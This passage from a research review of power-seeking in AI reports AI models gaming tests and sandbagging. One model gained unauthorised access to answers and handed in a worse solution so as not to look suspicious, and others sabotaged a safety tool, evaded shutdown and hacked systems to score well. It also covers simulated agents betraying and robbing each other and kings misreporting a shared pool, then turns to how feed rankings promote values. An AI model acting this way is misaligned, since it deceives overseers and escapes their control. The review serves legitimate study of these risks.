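Variety in training may be part of the explanation. Suppose a model trains for 10,000 rounds, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 100 rounds of practice, while the habit of working out what the grader wants may help in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, treats such reasoning more formally, using a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition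 to describe quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

The same logic could favour collecting access and resources, if these help with many kinds of task. It gives less reason to expect a desire for rank, which rarely helps a coding agent pass a test. Public image falls in between, because a grader that cannot check everything rewards work that looks correct, so a reward-seeker has to care about appearances. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately handed in a worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This resembles the value of face, but the model had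 a practical reason to avoid suspicion.

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, while Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Modern training evidently doesn't have to produce frequent cheating. These rates don't measure whether a model values power. They also don't directly measure reward-seeking, because a model can exploit a loophole out of habit without thinking about the grader.

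### Talk of power and acts of power

None of these experiments reliably measures how often power themes appear in models' answers. Dictatorship, enslavement and hacked servers are reported as examples, which are chosen because they are striking. To measure the rate, researchers would have to ask questions that do not mention ruling, count the answers with power themes separately, and compare that count with the counts for other misaligned themes, such as cruelty or fraud.

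Anthropic's model sabotaged a safety tool, and the GPT-4.1 model trained on harmless cheating tried to evade shutdown in tests. Both acts protect a model from human control, which matters whatever the motive. But either model could have been seeking power as a means to some other goal, so neither act shows that the model valued control for its own sake.

The more dramatic incidents outside such experiments also seem to have been mostly attempts to score well. Booth writes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that in 2026 AI models hacked a multibillion-dollar company and meddled with government data to do well on tests, not to dominate the world. This difference affects the remedy, because better grading and closed loopholes should help with a model that pursues high scores, but one that pursues control could pass every improved test and wait.

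Some reward-seekers may treat approval as an end in itself, and others may seek it to avoid modification or gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure cannot distinguish the two. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* examines how such motives could lead to human disempowerment, and describes its analysis as inherently speculative. Offering a model extra access that cannot raise its score would help separate score-seekers from power-seekers.

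## Simulated communities and games in which agents can gain power

A model working alone has nobody to dominate, so researchers put several agents into a simulated town or a game with money at stake to see how they treat each other when one can gain an advantage. Researchers can change the agents' values while keeping the rules the same, or give one agent a stronger position without changing its values.

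### Points and restraint in text games

MACHIAVELLI, the benchmark on which Han and colleagues tested their steered model, is an early single-player example. Alexander Pan and colleagues released it in 2023. It consists of 134 interactive stories with more than half a million scenes, in which a player chooses a character's actions and earns points for reaching goals in the plot. A language model labelled the scenes for power-seeking, harm to others and ethical violations, so the researchers could compare an agent's score with its conduct.

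Pan and colleagues found some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically. Agents that had learned to maximise points tended to behave worse, and instructions to act ethically made language-model agents less harmful, though these agents often scored fewer points. The trade-off was far from absolute, and the researchers concluded that an agent can be both competent and moral. But the writers of the stories decided which choices were rewarded, so an agent that takes a throne by scheming may have learned only that scheming works in stories about court intrigue. The other characters also follow a fixed text, so they cannot learn to distrust an agent that lies.

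### A town with three factories

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated town called CIVA to test how each of Schwartz's ten values affects a community. (This is not the Zhang group that gave survey questions to 106 models.) Every character in CIVA is a language model that can respond to the others. In the main experiments, the residents are 25 copies of GPT-4o, and the town has three factories. Each resident starts with seven to nine units of cash and needs about one a day. The simulation removes any resident who cannot pay.

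Every day the residents exchange short messages and choose a main action. They can commit to a factory, explore the town, do nothing, or pay to raise a new resident, who later sends back part of its wages. They can also give cash to a neighbour, attack one, or propose that their factory absorb another. A factory's output depends on its number of workers n, who share it equally:

output = capacity / (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

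With six workers, a factory runs at half its capacity, and with twelve, at 86%. An attack's chance of success follows a similar curve. It is 50% if both sides have equal cash and 73% if the attacker has one unit more. A successful attacker eliminates the victim and takes all its cash, while a failed attack has no effect, so the attacker's only risk is that neighbours may remember the attack.

The agents' values come from prompts. The power prompt describes a resident who pursues authority, dominance and influence and believes that "strength defines respect and survival". Zhang and colleagues checked the prompts with the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. GPT-4o initially scored 3.19 out of 6 on power, the lowest of its ten value scores. Its power score rose to 5.97 with the power prompt and fell to 1.11 with a prompt to reject power. Across all the prompts, related and opposed values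 moved in the direction that Schwartz's circle predicts only about 47% of the time. This is roughly what chance would produce, although Zhang and colleagues call it high.

### More betrayal, and more alliances

When all the residents had the power prompt, the population stayed low. The score for cooperation minus betrayal fell from 0.9 to 0.7. As Zhang and colleagues define it, this score simplifies to a share:

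score = cooperative acts / (cooperative acts + betrayals)

Betrayals therefore rose from about 10% to about 30% of these acts. The largest group of residents who could all reach each other through chains of messages also shrank, from 95% of the population to 80%.

Output per resident rose, but much of the rise could have come from fewer residents sharing the same factories rather than from any benefit of ambition. If one factory had the town's whole capacity of 25 units, 24 workers would get 1.04 units each, while 12 workers would get 1.79 each without working any better.

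Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 read the logs and count seven kinds of behaviour. Emphasis on power correlated at .87 with both betrayal and deception. With the prompt to reject power, the correlations were −.87 and −.97. In one log, a resident with the power prompt invited a neighbour to join a "guaranteed attack" on a third resident, then attacked the neighbour.

Power also correlated with cooperation (.67), and Zhang and colleagues infer that power promotes cooperation to some extent. The definitions explain at least part of this correlation. GPT-5's instructions listed alliances and joint attacks as cooperation, so a gang of robbers would count as cooperative. The instructions also defined betrayal as harm to an ally, which requires an alliance first, so a resident who befriends neighbours in order to rob them raises the counts of both cooperation and betrayal.

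### Why rejecting power also weakened the town

Zhang and colleagues found that towns that reject power are less sturdy, which is surprising if power causes betrayal. They started towns with between 3 and 33 residents, gave half of the agents a value prompt, and estimated how the population tended to change at each size. A town's population tends to return to a stable size after a disturbance, but the town usually dies out if its population falls below a smaller size, called the tipping point. The difference between the two sizes is the town's safety margin. For example, a town that settles at 24 residents and has its tipping point at 5 can lose up to 19 before it is likely to collapse.

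| Prompt given to half of the agents | Distance between the two sizes |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| Reject tradition | 21.4 |
| Reject power | 11.2 |
| Reject benevolence | 5.4 |

Based on the logs, Zhang and colleagues explain that residents who rejected power enforced equality so strongly that they had little incentive to expand. One of these residents kept giving a neighbour a unit of cash for the sake of equality, and noted sadly that others were still starving.

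Under the town's rules, this attitude can keep production too low. Suppose 24 residents are spread evenly across the three factories, which have equal capacity. Together they produce about 16 units a day and need about 24. If one factory absorbed the other two and everyone worked there, they would produce almost 25. Somebody has to push mergers through, but the prompt for funding a merger describes it as a "workplace conquest", with an attacker and a defender. An agent instructed to avoid domination may well refuse to take part. Counting mergers under each prompt would test this explanation.

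Rejecting power also differs from being indifferent to it. The prompt to reject power told agents to resist hierarchy, which is itself a strong value. Agents without a prompt had a moderate interest in power and did better, which fits Schwartz and Bardi's suggestion that societies need to treat some pursuit of power as legitimate. However, the comparison of safety margins did not include agents with the power prompt, so it cannot show which extreme is more dangerous.

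The share of power-minded residents also matters. In towns of 15, Zhang and colleagues gave the power prompt to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the agents and saw an abrupt change near 75%. In an appendix, they describe the population measure as already approaching zero at around 50%. The threshold's location is uncertain because they tested only five levels, with three runs at each. If there is a threshold, a test with a few power-minded agents could look harmless and be a poor guide to how a town full of them would behave.

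Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They deliberately made the town poor, which makes cooperation more important, and they do not expect the same dynamics in a rich or well-governed community. Prompts produce temporary tendencies and may also disturb other values. GPT-5 may share biases with the agents it judged, although a manual check of 30 random samples found no errors. A second model, from Mistral, showed similar patterns, but the experiment with a larger town of 100 residents covered only benevolence. The lack of a penalty for failed attacks seems at least as important as any of these limits. Most real communities punish attempted robbery, and a fine for failed attacks might have prevented much of the damage.

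### Bosses and kings

In CIVA everyone begins in much the same position. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave the agents no values at all and changed only who had power. He adapted an experiment with people by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round an agent may take up to $30, in steps of $3. What remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, unless less than $12 is left, in which case the pool collapses. Each agent earns:

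payoff = amount taken / 3 + amount remaining / 4

An agent that takes $30 earns $10 from it. If it had left the money in the pool, each of the four agents would have earned $7.50. By taking it, the agent gains $2.50 and each of the others loses $7.50.

Borah compared four versions of the game. In the first, everyone has equal rights and chooses at the same time. In the second, three workers choose first, and a boss sees their choices before taking up to $30. In the third, a king also chooses last but may take everything that is left. In the fourth, the king first announces the size of the pool to the three peasants, who cannot check it. All four agents in a game are copies of the same model.

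| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of five runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds. Across all eleven models that Borah tested, survival fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could misreport the pool. Five runs per model is a small sample, but the overall pattern is clear.

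The king's share of what the peasants had left varied widely, at 96.1% for GPT-4o-mini, 29.7% for GPT-4o and 15.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash. Borah stresses that the pool collapsed sooner in models whose leaders took a larger share, with a correlation of −.86, but this is less informative than it appears because a leader who takes more empties the pool faster by definition. Some peasants also took more than their fair share. GPT-5's did so in 63.7% of cases, compared with 70.3% for its king, and o4-mini's did so every time.

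A king earns less by emptying the pool early. Suppose each peasant takes $12, which leaves $84. A king who takes it all earns $28 and ends the game. A king who takes $24 earns $8 plus a quarter of the remaining $60, or $23 in total, and the pool is full again in the next round, so he would earn $276 over twelve rounds. In a separate test of such choices, all six models in the table gave the right answer at least 92% of the time. But as with the questionnaires, correct answers did not predict conduct. GPT-4o-mini also chose a sustainable amount in each of 50 questions, yet its games with a king ended after one round.

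People with the same power took less than most of the models did. The 19 human kings in the original experiment took an average of $18.16. In the first round, GPT-4o's king took $17.40, GPT-5's $25.80, Llama's $60 and GPT-4o-mini's $72.60. The models had more reason to hold back, because the humans played only once and had no future pool to protect. Framing also greatly affected how much people took. In another version of the experiment, with equivalent payoffs, players contributed their own money to a common fund, and the kings took only 63 cents on average.

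Kings who could announce the size of the pool gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually one that was too low. Borah treats this as deception that helps the king take more, and the king's average share did rise by 13.5 percentage points. But it rose for only three of the six models in the table and fell for the other three. Low figures, though still deceptive, may also have helped preserve the pool in some rounds by persuading the peasants to take less. The king played by o3 misreported the pool in 90.7% of rounds, yet it took 20.5% of what was left, compared with 41.9% when it made no announcements, and the pool lasted slightly longer on average.

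### Authority without force

Agents can also gain influence through ordinary discussion. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen et al., 2026) simulated a village for 30 rounds to see whether it would come to resemble the sociologist Fei Xiaotong's description of rural China, in which obligation and trust weaken with social distance. The village had 18 agents, all running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Twelve belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no relatives.

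In each round, the agents form communities, discuss who should produce which goods, and then choose their own work. They don't vote, and no rule enforces their proposals. Ji and colleagues measure an agent's authority by how often its proposals are adopted. Agents who made more proposals had more authority, with regression coefficients of 0.82 when everyone had similar skills and 0.78 when the groups had complementary skills. Authority did not reliably depend on how much an agent communicated, how well off it was or how strong its social identity was.

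Making proposals is a plausible route to authority, since people who set the agenda at meetings often get their way. However, part of the link between proposing and standing may come from the measure itself, because an agent that makes no proposals cannot have any adopted. The share of each agent's proposals that others accept would be a better measure of standing.

The village also became rigid. On an index of how settled the division of labour was, it scored 0.972 when agents had similar skills and 0.985 when their skills were complementary. With similar skills, only 6.9% of proposals went from one family to the other, compared with about 24% if agents had addressed each other at random. No prompt told the agents to value power, so these results suggest that hierarchies and closed groups can form without such an instruction. However, Ji and colleagues gave the agents family ties and a fixed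 sequence of emotional and moral reasoning steps. They found that the results depended on this design, so agents built differently may not behave the same way.

### Superiors and subordinates

Language models tend to defer to existing ranks. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) assigned models to 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or bishop and priest, and gave each role a short personal description. Human judges agreed that 96.5% of the resulting pairs were unequal in status.

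In one experiment, an agent tried to change another agent's mind on a matter such as health or finance. In a second experiment, an agent made a request that the other agent should have refused. GPT-5 judged whether each attempt succeeded.

| Model | Persuasion by subordinate | Persuasion by superior | Harmful request by subordinate | Harmful request by superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
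| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

Superiors were more persuasive in all six models, and subordinates complied with their harmful requests more often. The gaps were only a few percentage points, but some were large in relative terms. GPT-5 complied about 40% more often when the harmful request came from a superior. Rank mattered most in the first few exchanges, and the gap in persuasion was smaller in larger models.

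The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's verdicts in only about four out of five cases, and the compliance gap for the larger Llama model is 2.1 points in one of the paper's tables and 1.1 in another. The direction of the difference is more credible because it is the same for every model in the main comparison.

Vijjini and colleagues also told the models not to show these effects. Superiors then persuaded GPT-5 1.8% of the time, and subordinates 1.6%. This removed the bias but made GPT-5 nearly impossible to persuade, even though a useful colleague should change its mind when given a good argument. The instruction had much less effect on the small open models.

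Agents that defer to job titles could entrench a hierarchy even if none of them seeks power. In an office where agents handle routine decisions, a senior manager's agent would win slightly more arguments because of the manager's title. This small advantage may add up over thousands of decisions.

### A value or a script

All these agents were playing roles, so their behavior may not show that they want power. In PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, Vijjini says, "When we tell a chatbot it's the boss, it starts talking like a boss." GPT-4.1, for example, used "we" more and "I" less as a superior than as a subordinate, a pattern that psychologists have found in human leaders.

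CIVA is especially open to the objection that its agents are playing a role. Zhang and colleagues write that the agents interact without explicit role-play, but every prompt includes an instruction, in capital letters, not to act out of character. Each also includes the rule that cash makes a resident stronger and more likely to defeat others in attacks. Adding a prompt that ties strength to respect and survival comes close to telling the agents to rob their neighbours. The betrayals therefore show mainly that GPT-4o can work out what a power-hungry townsman would do and act that way for many days.

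Borah's results are harder to dismiss as acting. He repeated the king game with "peasant" and "king" replaced by the neutral names "Agent A" and "Agent D". GPT-4o-mini's leader still took 98.3% of what was left and GPT-4o's took 30.0%, almost exactly as before, so the word "king" was not the cause, at least for these two models. The rules alone might still evoke the textbook tragedy of the commons, in which villagers ruin a shared pasture, but that story would then have had to affect the two models in opposite ways.

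These games do not show that the models value power. A king who empties the pool in the first round loses both his income and his kingdom, so short-sightedness explains this behaviour better than a desire for wealth or control. On the other hand, GPT-4o's apparent restraint may be partly strategic. In one of the games in which its kingdom survived, the king took little until the last round, when no future pool remained to protect, and then took a large share. A patient egoist would do the same, so we cannot tell from survival rates alone whether an agent is an egoist or cares about the peasants.

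Samples of the models' written reasoning offer some further evidence. Borah had two people judge whether each sample showed concern for the group or only for the agent's own payoff. GPT-5's reasoning showed concern for the group in 80% of samples when it was a boss, in 25% when it was a king, and in none when it was a king who could misreport the pool. These percentages are rough, since there were only about ten samples for each role. Still, GPT-5's concern for others varied so much with its position that it seems to reflect opportunity more than a settled value. A value in Schwartz's sense holds across situations, so neither the boss's kindness nor the king's selfishness would qualify.

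An agent that is only following a script can still do harm, because companies do give agents roles. A purchasing agent told to negotiate ruthlessly costs the supplier as much as one that values winning. But the company can change the script, and a few sentences of instruction greatly changed GPT-4o's conduct in CIVA. A value that a model acquired in training might persist despite new instructions.

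It is uncertain how well these simulations predict the behavior of real groups of agents. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a society of agents needs individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy and a large population with lasting relationships, and that no existing system has all four. They also argue that researchers should study such societies in their own right instead of treating them as models of human ones. Simulated agents may live in villages or starve, but agents in use work for competing owners, who can give them larger budgets or switch them off. An agent's power may therefore depend more on its owner's resources than on what it does to other agents.

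## Which values a social media feed promotes

A social media feed can promote some values over others even though it has no role to play, unlike the kings and bosses in the simulations. Two studies from 2026 measured this on X, formerly Twitter, using the 19 values of Schwartz's revised theory. Their results seem to conflict at first, and neither supports the simple claim that the feed promotes power.

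### How a formula without values promotes them

In simplified form, engagement ranking gives each post this score:

score = sum over reactions of (weight of the reaction × predicted probability of the reaction)

The company chooses how much weight each predicted reaction has in a post's score. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's photo of her garden and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. The user has a 2% chance of liking a stranger's boast about firing lazy staff and a 2% chance of replying. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.027 = 0.127 and the boast scores 0.02 + 0.54 = 0.56. The boast therefore ranks above the photo, but the order would reverse if likes and replies had equal weight.

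The formula would treat an appeal for a food bank the same as the boast if the appeal drew as many replies. The values a feed promotes therefore depend on what people react to and which reactions the company counts most.

Companies have a strong reason to rank feeds by engagement. Cunningham reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that in experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently spend more time on a platform and are more likely to keep using it than people with chronological feeds. But in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users only slightly preferred the posts in their engagement-ranked feed to those in a chronological one. They were less likely to prefer the political posts that the ranking selected.

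### What the feed contains

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, collected posts from American users' "For You" feeds, which X ranks for each user. GPT-4o rated every post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values. To measure how prominent a value was in a feed, the researchers added up its ratings and gave less weight to posts further down:

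strength of a value = sum over posts of (rating of post i / log₂(i + 2))

Numbering starts at i = 0, so the first post gets full weight, the third gets half and the fifteenth gets a quarter. A feed of 20 posts that all expressed a value as strongly as possible would score 42.4.

Values focused on the individual averaged 4.14, and values focused on society averaged 1.55. Much of the difference comes from hedonism (8.86) and stimulation (7.13), the two strongest values. The other individual values, including dominance, resources, face, achievement, and independent thought and action, averaged only about 3. The typical feed in this study was therefore more about fun and novelty than about rank, wealth or reputation.

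However, GPT-4o's ratings of power values may be unreliable. One post said its author became a vice president at Amazon because managers fought for the author's promotions and raises. GPT-4o gave it 6 for achievement, 3 for dominance and 2 for face, but 0 for resources. It also gave 0 for resources to a post about a huge new computing cluster at Tesla. In a check against human ratings, GPT-4o's average error on dominance, resources and face was slightly smaller than that of an individual human rater. But most posts express none of these values, so a rater that always answered 0 might also have a small average error.

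People also disagree about which values a post expresses. For *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), 1,079 Americans each rated 30 posts. Two people's ratings of the same post correlated at only .20 on average, and a person's ratings correlated with those of an untrained GPT-4o at .17. How much raters held a value themselves predicted whether they saw it in a post for dominance and resources, but not for face. Two users could therefore disagree about how much of the same feed concerns power.

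### What the ranking adds

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares two feeds to study what the ranking does, because a feed's contents also depend on whom users follow and what those people write. In September and October 2024, 715 American users installed a browser extension that collected their "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which contains posts from the accounts they follow. The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed. They labeled the posts with a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on human ratings and adjusted for differences between raters.

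| Group of values | Effect of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Conservation | +0.133 |
| Openness to change | +0.034 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.054 |

A positive coefficient means that the ranking promoted posts expressing a value, and a negative one means that it demoted them. Among the narrower values, the ranking most strongly promoted following rules (0.023), societal security (0.021) and tradition (0.017). It demoted caring (−0.012), dependability (−0.009) and universal concern (−0.006), which is the commitment to equality and justice for everyone.

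The ranking slightly demoted self-enhancement, a group of values that combines dominance, resources and face with achievement. This result is for the group as a whole, so the ranking could, for example, have demoted posts about achievement but promoted posts about reputation. Separate coefficients for the narrower values are less informative than they look, because Epstein and colleagues calculated them from four underlying dimensions. The coefficient for dominance therefore depends partly on which other values tend to appear in the same posts.

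This is still evidence against the common suspicion that engagement ranking rewards displays of status, but it covers only posts from accounts that people already follow. "For You" feeds also show posts from strangers, and status displays may do better among those.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose 30 of every 100 posts from followed accounts are about having fun and 5 are about tradition, while the "For You" feed has 27 and 9. The ranking has reduced the share of posts about fun and nearly doubled the share about tradition, but posts about fun are still three times as common. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured something like the 27 and the 9, and Epstein and colleagues measured changes like those from 30 to 27 and from 5 to 9. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' claim that engagement feeds "prioritize" individualistic values goes further than their data,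 which include no unranked feed for comparison.

The timing may matter too. Epstein and colleagues collected their feeds in the weeks before a presidential election, when posts about law and security may have drawn unusual attention. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected theirs in 2025.

### The weight of a reply

Epstein and colleagues also tested whether the ranking promotes the values that users themselves hold. For each user, they ranked the 19 values by personal importance and by how much the feed promoted them, then correlated the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The average correlation was −.150, so the feed tended to promote values that users cared about less. The values in posts from accounts that users followed correlated positively with users' own, at .302, so their choice of accounts does not explain the mismatch.

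| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking promoted | −.229 | −.041 |
| Values users thought it promoted | .031 | .162 |
| Values in posts they liked | .254 | .222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | .408 | .284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −.070 | .056 |

In a second study by the same team, the correlation between users' own values and the values the ranking promoted was again negative for Democrats (−.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (.037). Both groups thought the feed matched their values more closely than it did.

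The researchers propose that replies explain this result. People like and repost what fits their values, but they often reply to object. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions. But if a reply counts 27 times as much as any other reaction, replies make up about two thirds of the weighted total, and each angry reply brings the user more posts that anger them.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. It rests on 961 reactions from 149 people, and only about 65 of those reactions (6.8%) were replies. Part of the gap between the parties may also be unrelated to replies. If the ranking promoted tradition and security equally for everyone, it would still suit Republicans better because they tend to care more about those values. In a popular account republished by Stuff, a South African website, members of the team call the weight on replies "the smoking gun". In their paper, they are more careful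 and write that future work must test the mechanism causally.

X may also have changed since then. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying that the ranking no longer favours replies in this way. He said predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that provoke anger. According to Bier, the company then boosted predicted replies 15-fold for friends' posts, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the 2024 figures no longer apply, but his account supports the idea that replies were driving the feed.

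### Prestige without a boast

A feed can also favour people with high status, even if it demotes posts about status. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings don't account for who wrote a post. A billionaire's photo of his dog would score 0 on dominance, resources and face, but showing it at the top of a million feeds would give him more attention.

The psychologist William Brady and his colleagues argue that people are biased towards learning from information that is prestigious, in-group, moral or emotional (PRIME). Globeistan's *Social media algorithms warp how people learn from each other, research shows* explains that copying prestigious people used to be efficient because they were usually successful. Ranking posts by engagement amplifies PRIME information because it draws people's attention. People can then fake prestige to gain reach, which makes prestige a poor sign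 of success.

Suppose that 10 of 100 financial advisers are good and that 8 of those 10 look successful. If 9 of the other 90 also look successful, someone who follows a successful-looking adviser has a 47% chance of finding a good one. If feeds reward showing off, more of the 90 may learn to look successful, for example by renting a sports car for their videos. If their number rises from 9 to 45, the chance falls to 15%. Looking successful would then attract just as much attention but be a much weaker sign that an adviser is good.

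The argument is plausible, but it does not establish how much ranking adds to the attention that famous people would get anyway. A chronological feed also shows celebrities' posts to their millions of followers. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing how many people see similar posts from well-known and unknown accounts in ranked and chronological feeds.

### Whether the feed changes its users

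Neither study of X shows that a feed changes anyone's values. A user who sees many posts promoting hedonism may not come to value it more. To test this, researchers would have to change users' feeds and measure their values before and after.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* reports an experiment that raised or lowered users' exposure to posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and hostility to the other party. Users' feelings towards the other party shifted by two points on a 100-point scale, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. The shift is small, but because the researchers controlled the exposure, it is evidence that ranking can change attitudes.

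A short experiment on feelings about a rival party is weak evidence about power values. Such feelings probably change more easily than a value held since adolescence. But people use feeds for years, and a short experiment could miss a slow effect. A better test would vary the share of status-related posts for several months and measure values before and after with the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, which covers face (concern for one's public image).

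### Ranking by chosen values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mainly wanted to show that users could choose the values in their feeds. In their system, each user gives every value a weight between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more), and the computer calculates a score for each post:

score = sum over the 19 values of (user's weight × post's rating)

Posts appear in order from highest to lowest score, and ties keep their order from the original feed. Suppose Maya sets dominance to −1 and caring to +1, Leo does the reverse, and both leave the other values at 0.

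| Post's ratings | Maya's score | Leo's score |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance 5, caring 2 | −5 + 2 = −3 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Dominance 0, caring 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Dominance 5, caring 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither value | 0 | 0 |

Maya and Leo see the first two posts in opposite order. The third, which might be about a mayor who takes command of a flood rescue, ranks no higher for either of them than a post with neither value. Adding up the values cannot express a preference such as "show me authority when it helps people". The ratings also count only support for a value, so a post that attacks a tycoon's greed gets 0 for resources, just like a weather forecast. Turning down "wealth" would therefore hide praise of the rich without promoting criticism of them.

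In the first experiment, 141 people compared their ordinary feed with one ranked by a single value that mattered to them. They picked out the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. In the second, 250 people used sliders to set how much weight each value got. Those who moved one slider recognised the resulting feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved several. The sliders change the feed noticeably, but people find the change harder to recognise when they combine several values.

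Among people who could move all 19 sliders, the order of posts in the new feeds was almost unrelated to X's order, with an average rank correlation of .06. Self-transcendence rose most in strength, by 4.47. Self-enhancement also rose, by 1.27, because ranking by values favours posts that express some value over posts that express none. These users mostly asked for more concern for others, which X's own ranking had demoted in the 2024 study.

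Other tools already offer some of this control. Bluesky, a rival of X, lets users subscribe to different ranking algorithms, and *Alexandria* offers a library of 78 values for re-ranking feeds. Large platforms have less reason to offer such control, since ranking by engagement keeps people on the platform. But they may be underestimating what users would pay for. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* found that people were more likely to choose and to enjoy recommendations based on their actual preferences, but felt better off with recommendations based on their ideal ones, and were more willing to pay for that service and use it again. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested each person in a single session, so it remains unclear whether people would keep using the feeds they had designed.

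### Feeds for the status-minded

If users choose their own weights, people who prize power can fill their feeds with posts that express it. In the second experiment, people who could move every slider chose weights that correlated with their own values at .39 on average, and the correlation was positive for nearly all of them. The link is moderate, partly because people also used the value sliders to find topics. One participant turned up "achievement" to get more posts about AI. Someone who turns up "wealth" may only want news about mortgages.

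Few people seem likely to make such a choice. The first experiment used four of each participant's most important values, as long as they appeared in the feed. Of the 564 trials, 4 were for dominance, 8 for resources and 20 for face, compared with 84 for independent thought. This fits Schwartz and Bardi's finding that people tend to rank power last. But a small group could still matter, especially if it includes many people who run companies or hold office.

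Epstein told 404 Media that feeds that show people only their own values would be "a very scary and dark reality". He also speculated that many people would choose variety if they thought about what they wanted. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues write that there is still no strong evidence that social media trap people in bubbles. They also defend user control on principle, because it treats people as able to decide for themselves what to read.

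That defence is stronger here than for the ambitious office assistant, because Leo's weights change only his own feed, whereas the assistant writes emails to colleagues. His weights can still affect others by influencing the people who post. If 5% of users set dominance to +1, 30% set it to −1 and the rest leave it at 0, the average weight is −0.25, and boasting would lose reach overall. But a writer who makes a living from boasting could still find a devoted audience among the 5%, who would see little that contradicts him. With user-set weights, most people would probably see less status content, but it would fill more of the feed for those who already like it most.

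Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can raise or lower a value in their feeds, for instance to within a certain percentile of the population. Leo could then see more dominance than most users but could not remove caring altogether. They also suggest adding posts that express other values but have broad appeal. Either measure would make extreme feeds less likely, but someone has to set the limits and decide what counts as broad appeal. If the platform does this alone, it gains direct influence over which values its users see. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a company or government could use the same technique to impose values. As safeguards, they propose that users re-rank posts privately on their own devices and that outsiders use the value labels to check what a platform promotes.

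## Power and public image in chatbots and agents already in use

A chatbot writes its own answers, while a social media feed can only reorder what people have written. An agent can also change files, send messages and use other people's computers. Most of what we know about how these systems behave in ordinary use comes from their developers. Journalists and outside researchers add some evidence, mainly after something has gone wrong.

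### What Claude expresses to its users

Anthropic's own staff carried out the largest study of this kind, *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). They started with 700,000 conversations that people had on the Claude website during one week of February 2025. About 91% were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. A smaller Claude model filtered out mainly factual exchanges, such as checks of database code, which left 308,210 that called for some judgement.

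Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the values in each conversation, using one to four words per value. Huang and colleagues count as a value any normative consideration that seems to guide an answer, even if the model never states it. For example, if a user complains that her job isn't the one she signed up for, the label might be "personal agency" if Claude suggests reshaping the role, or "professional growth" if it suggests using the job to learn new skills.

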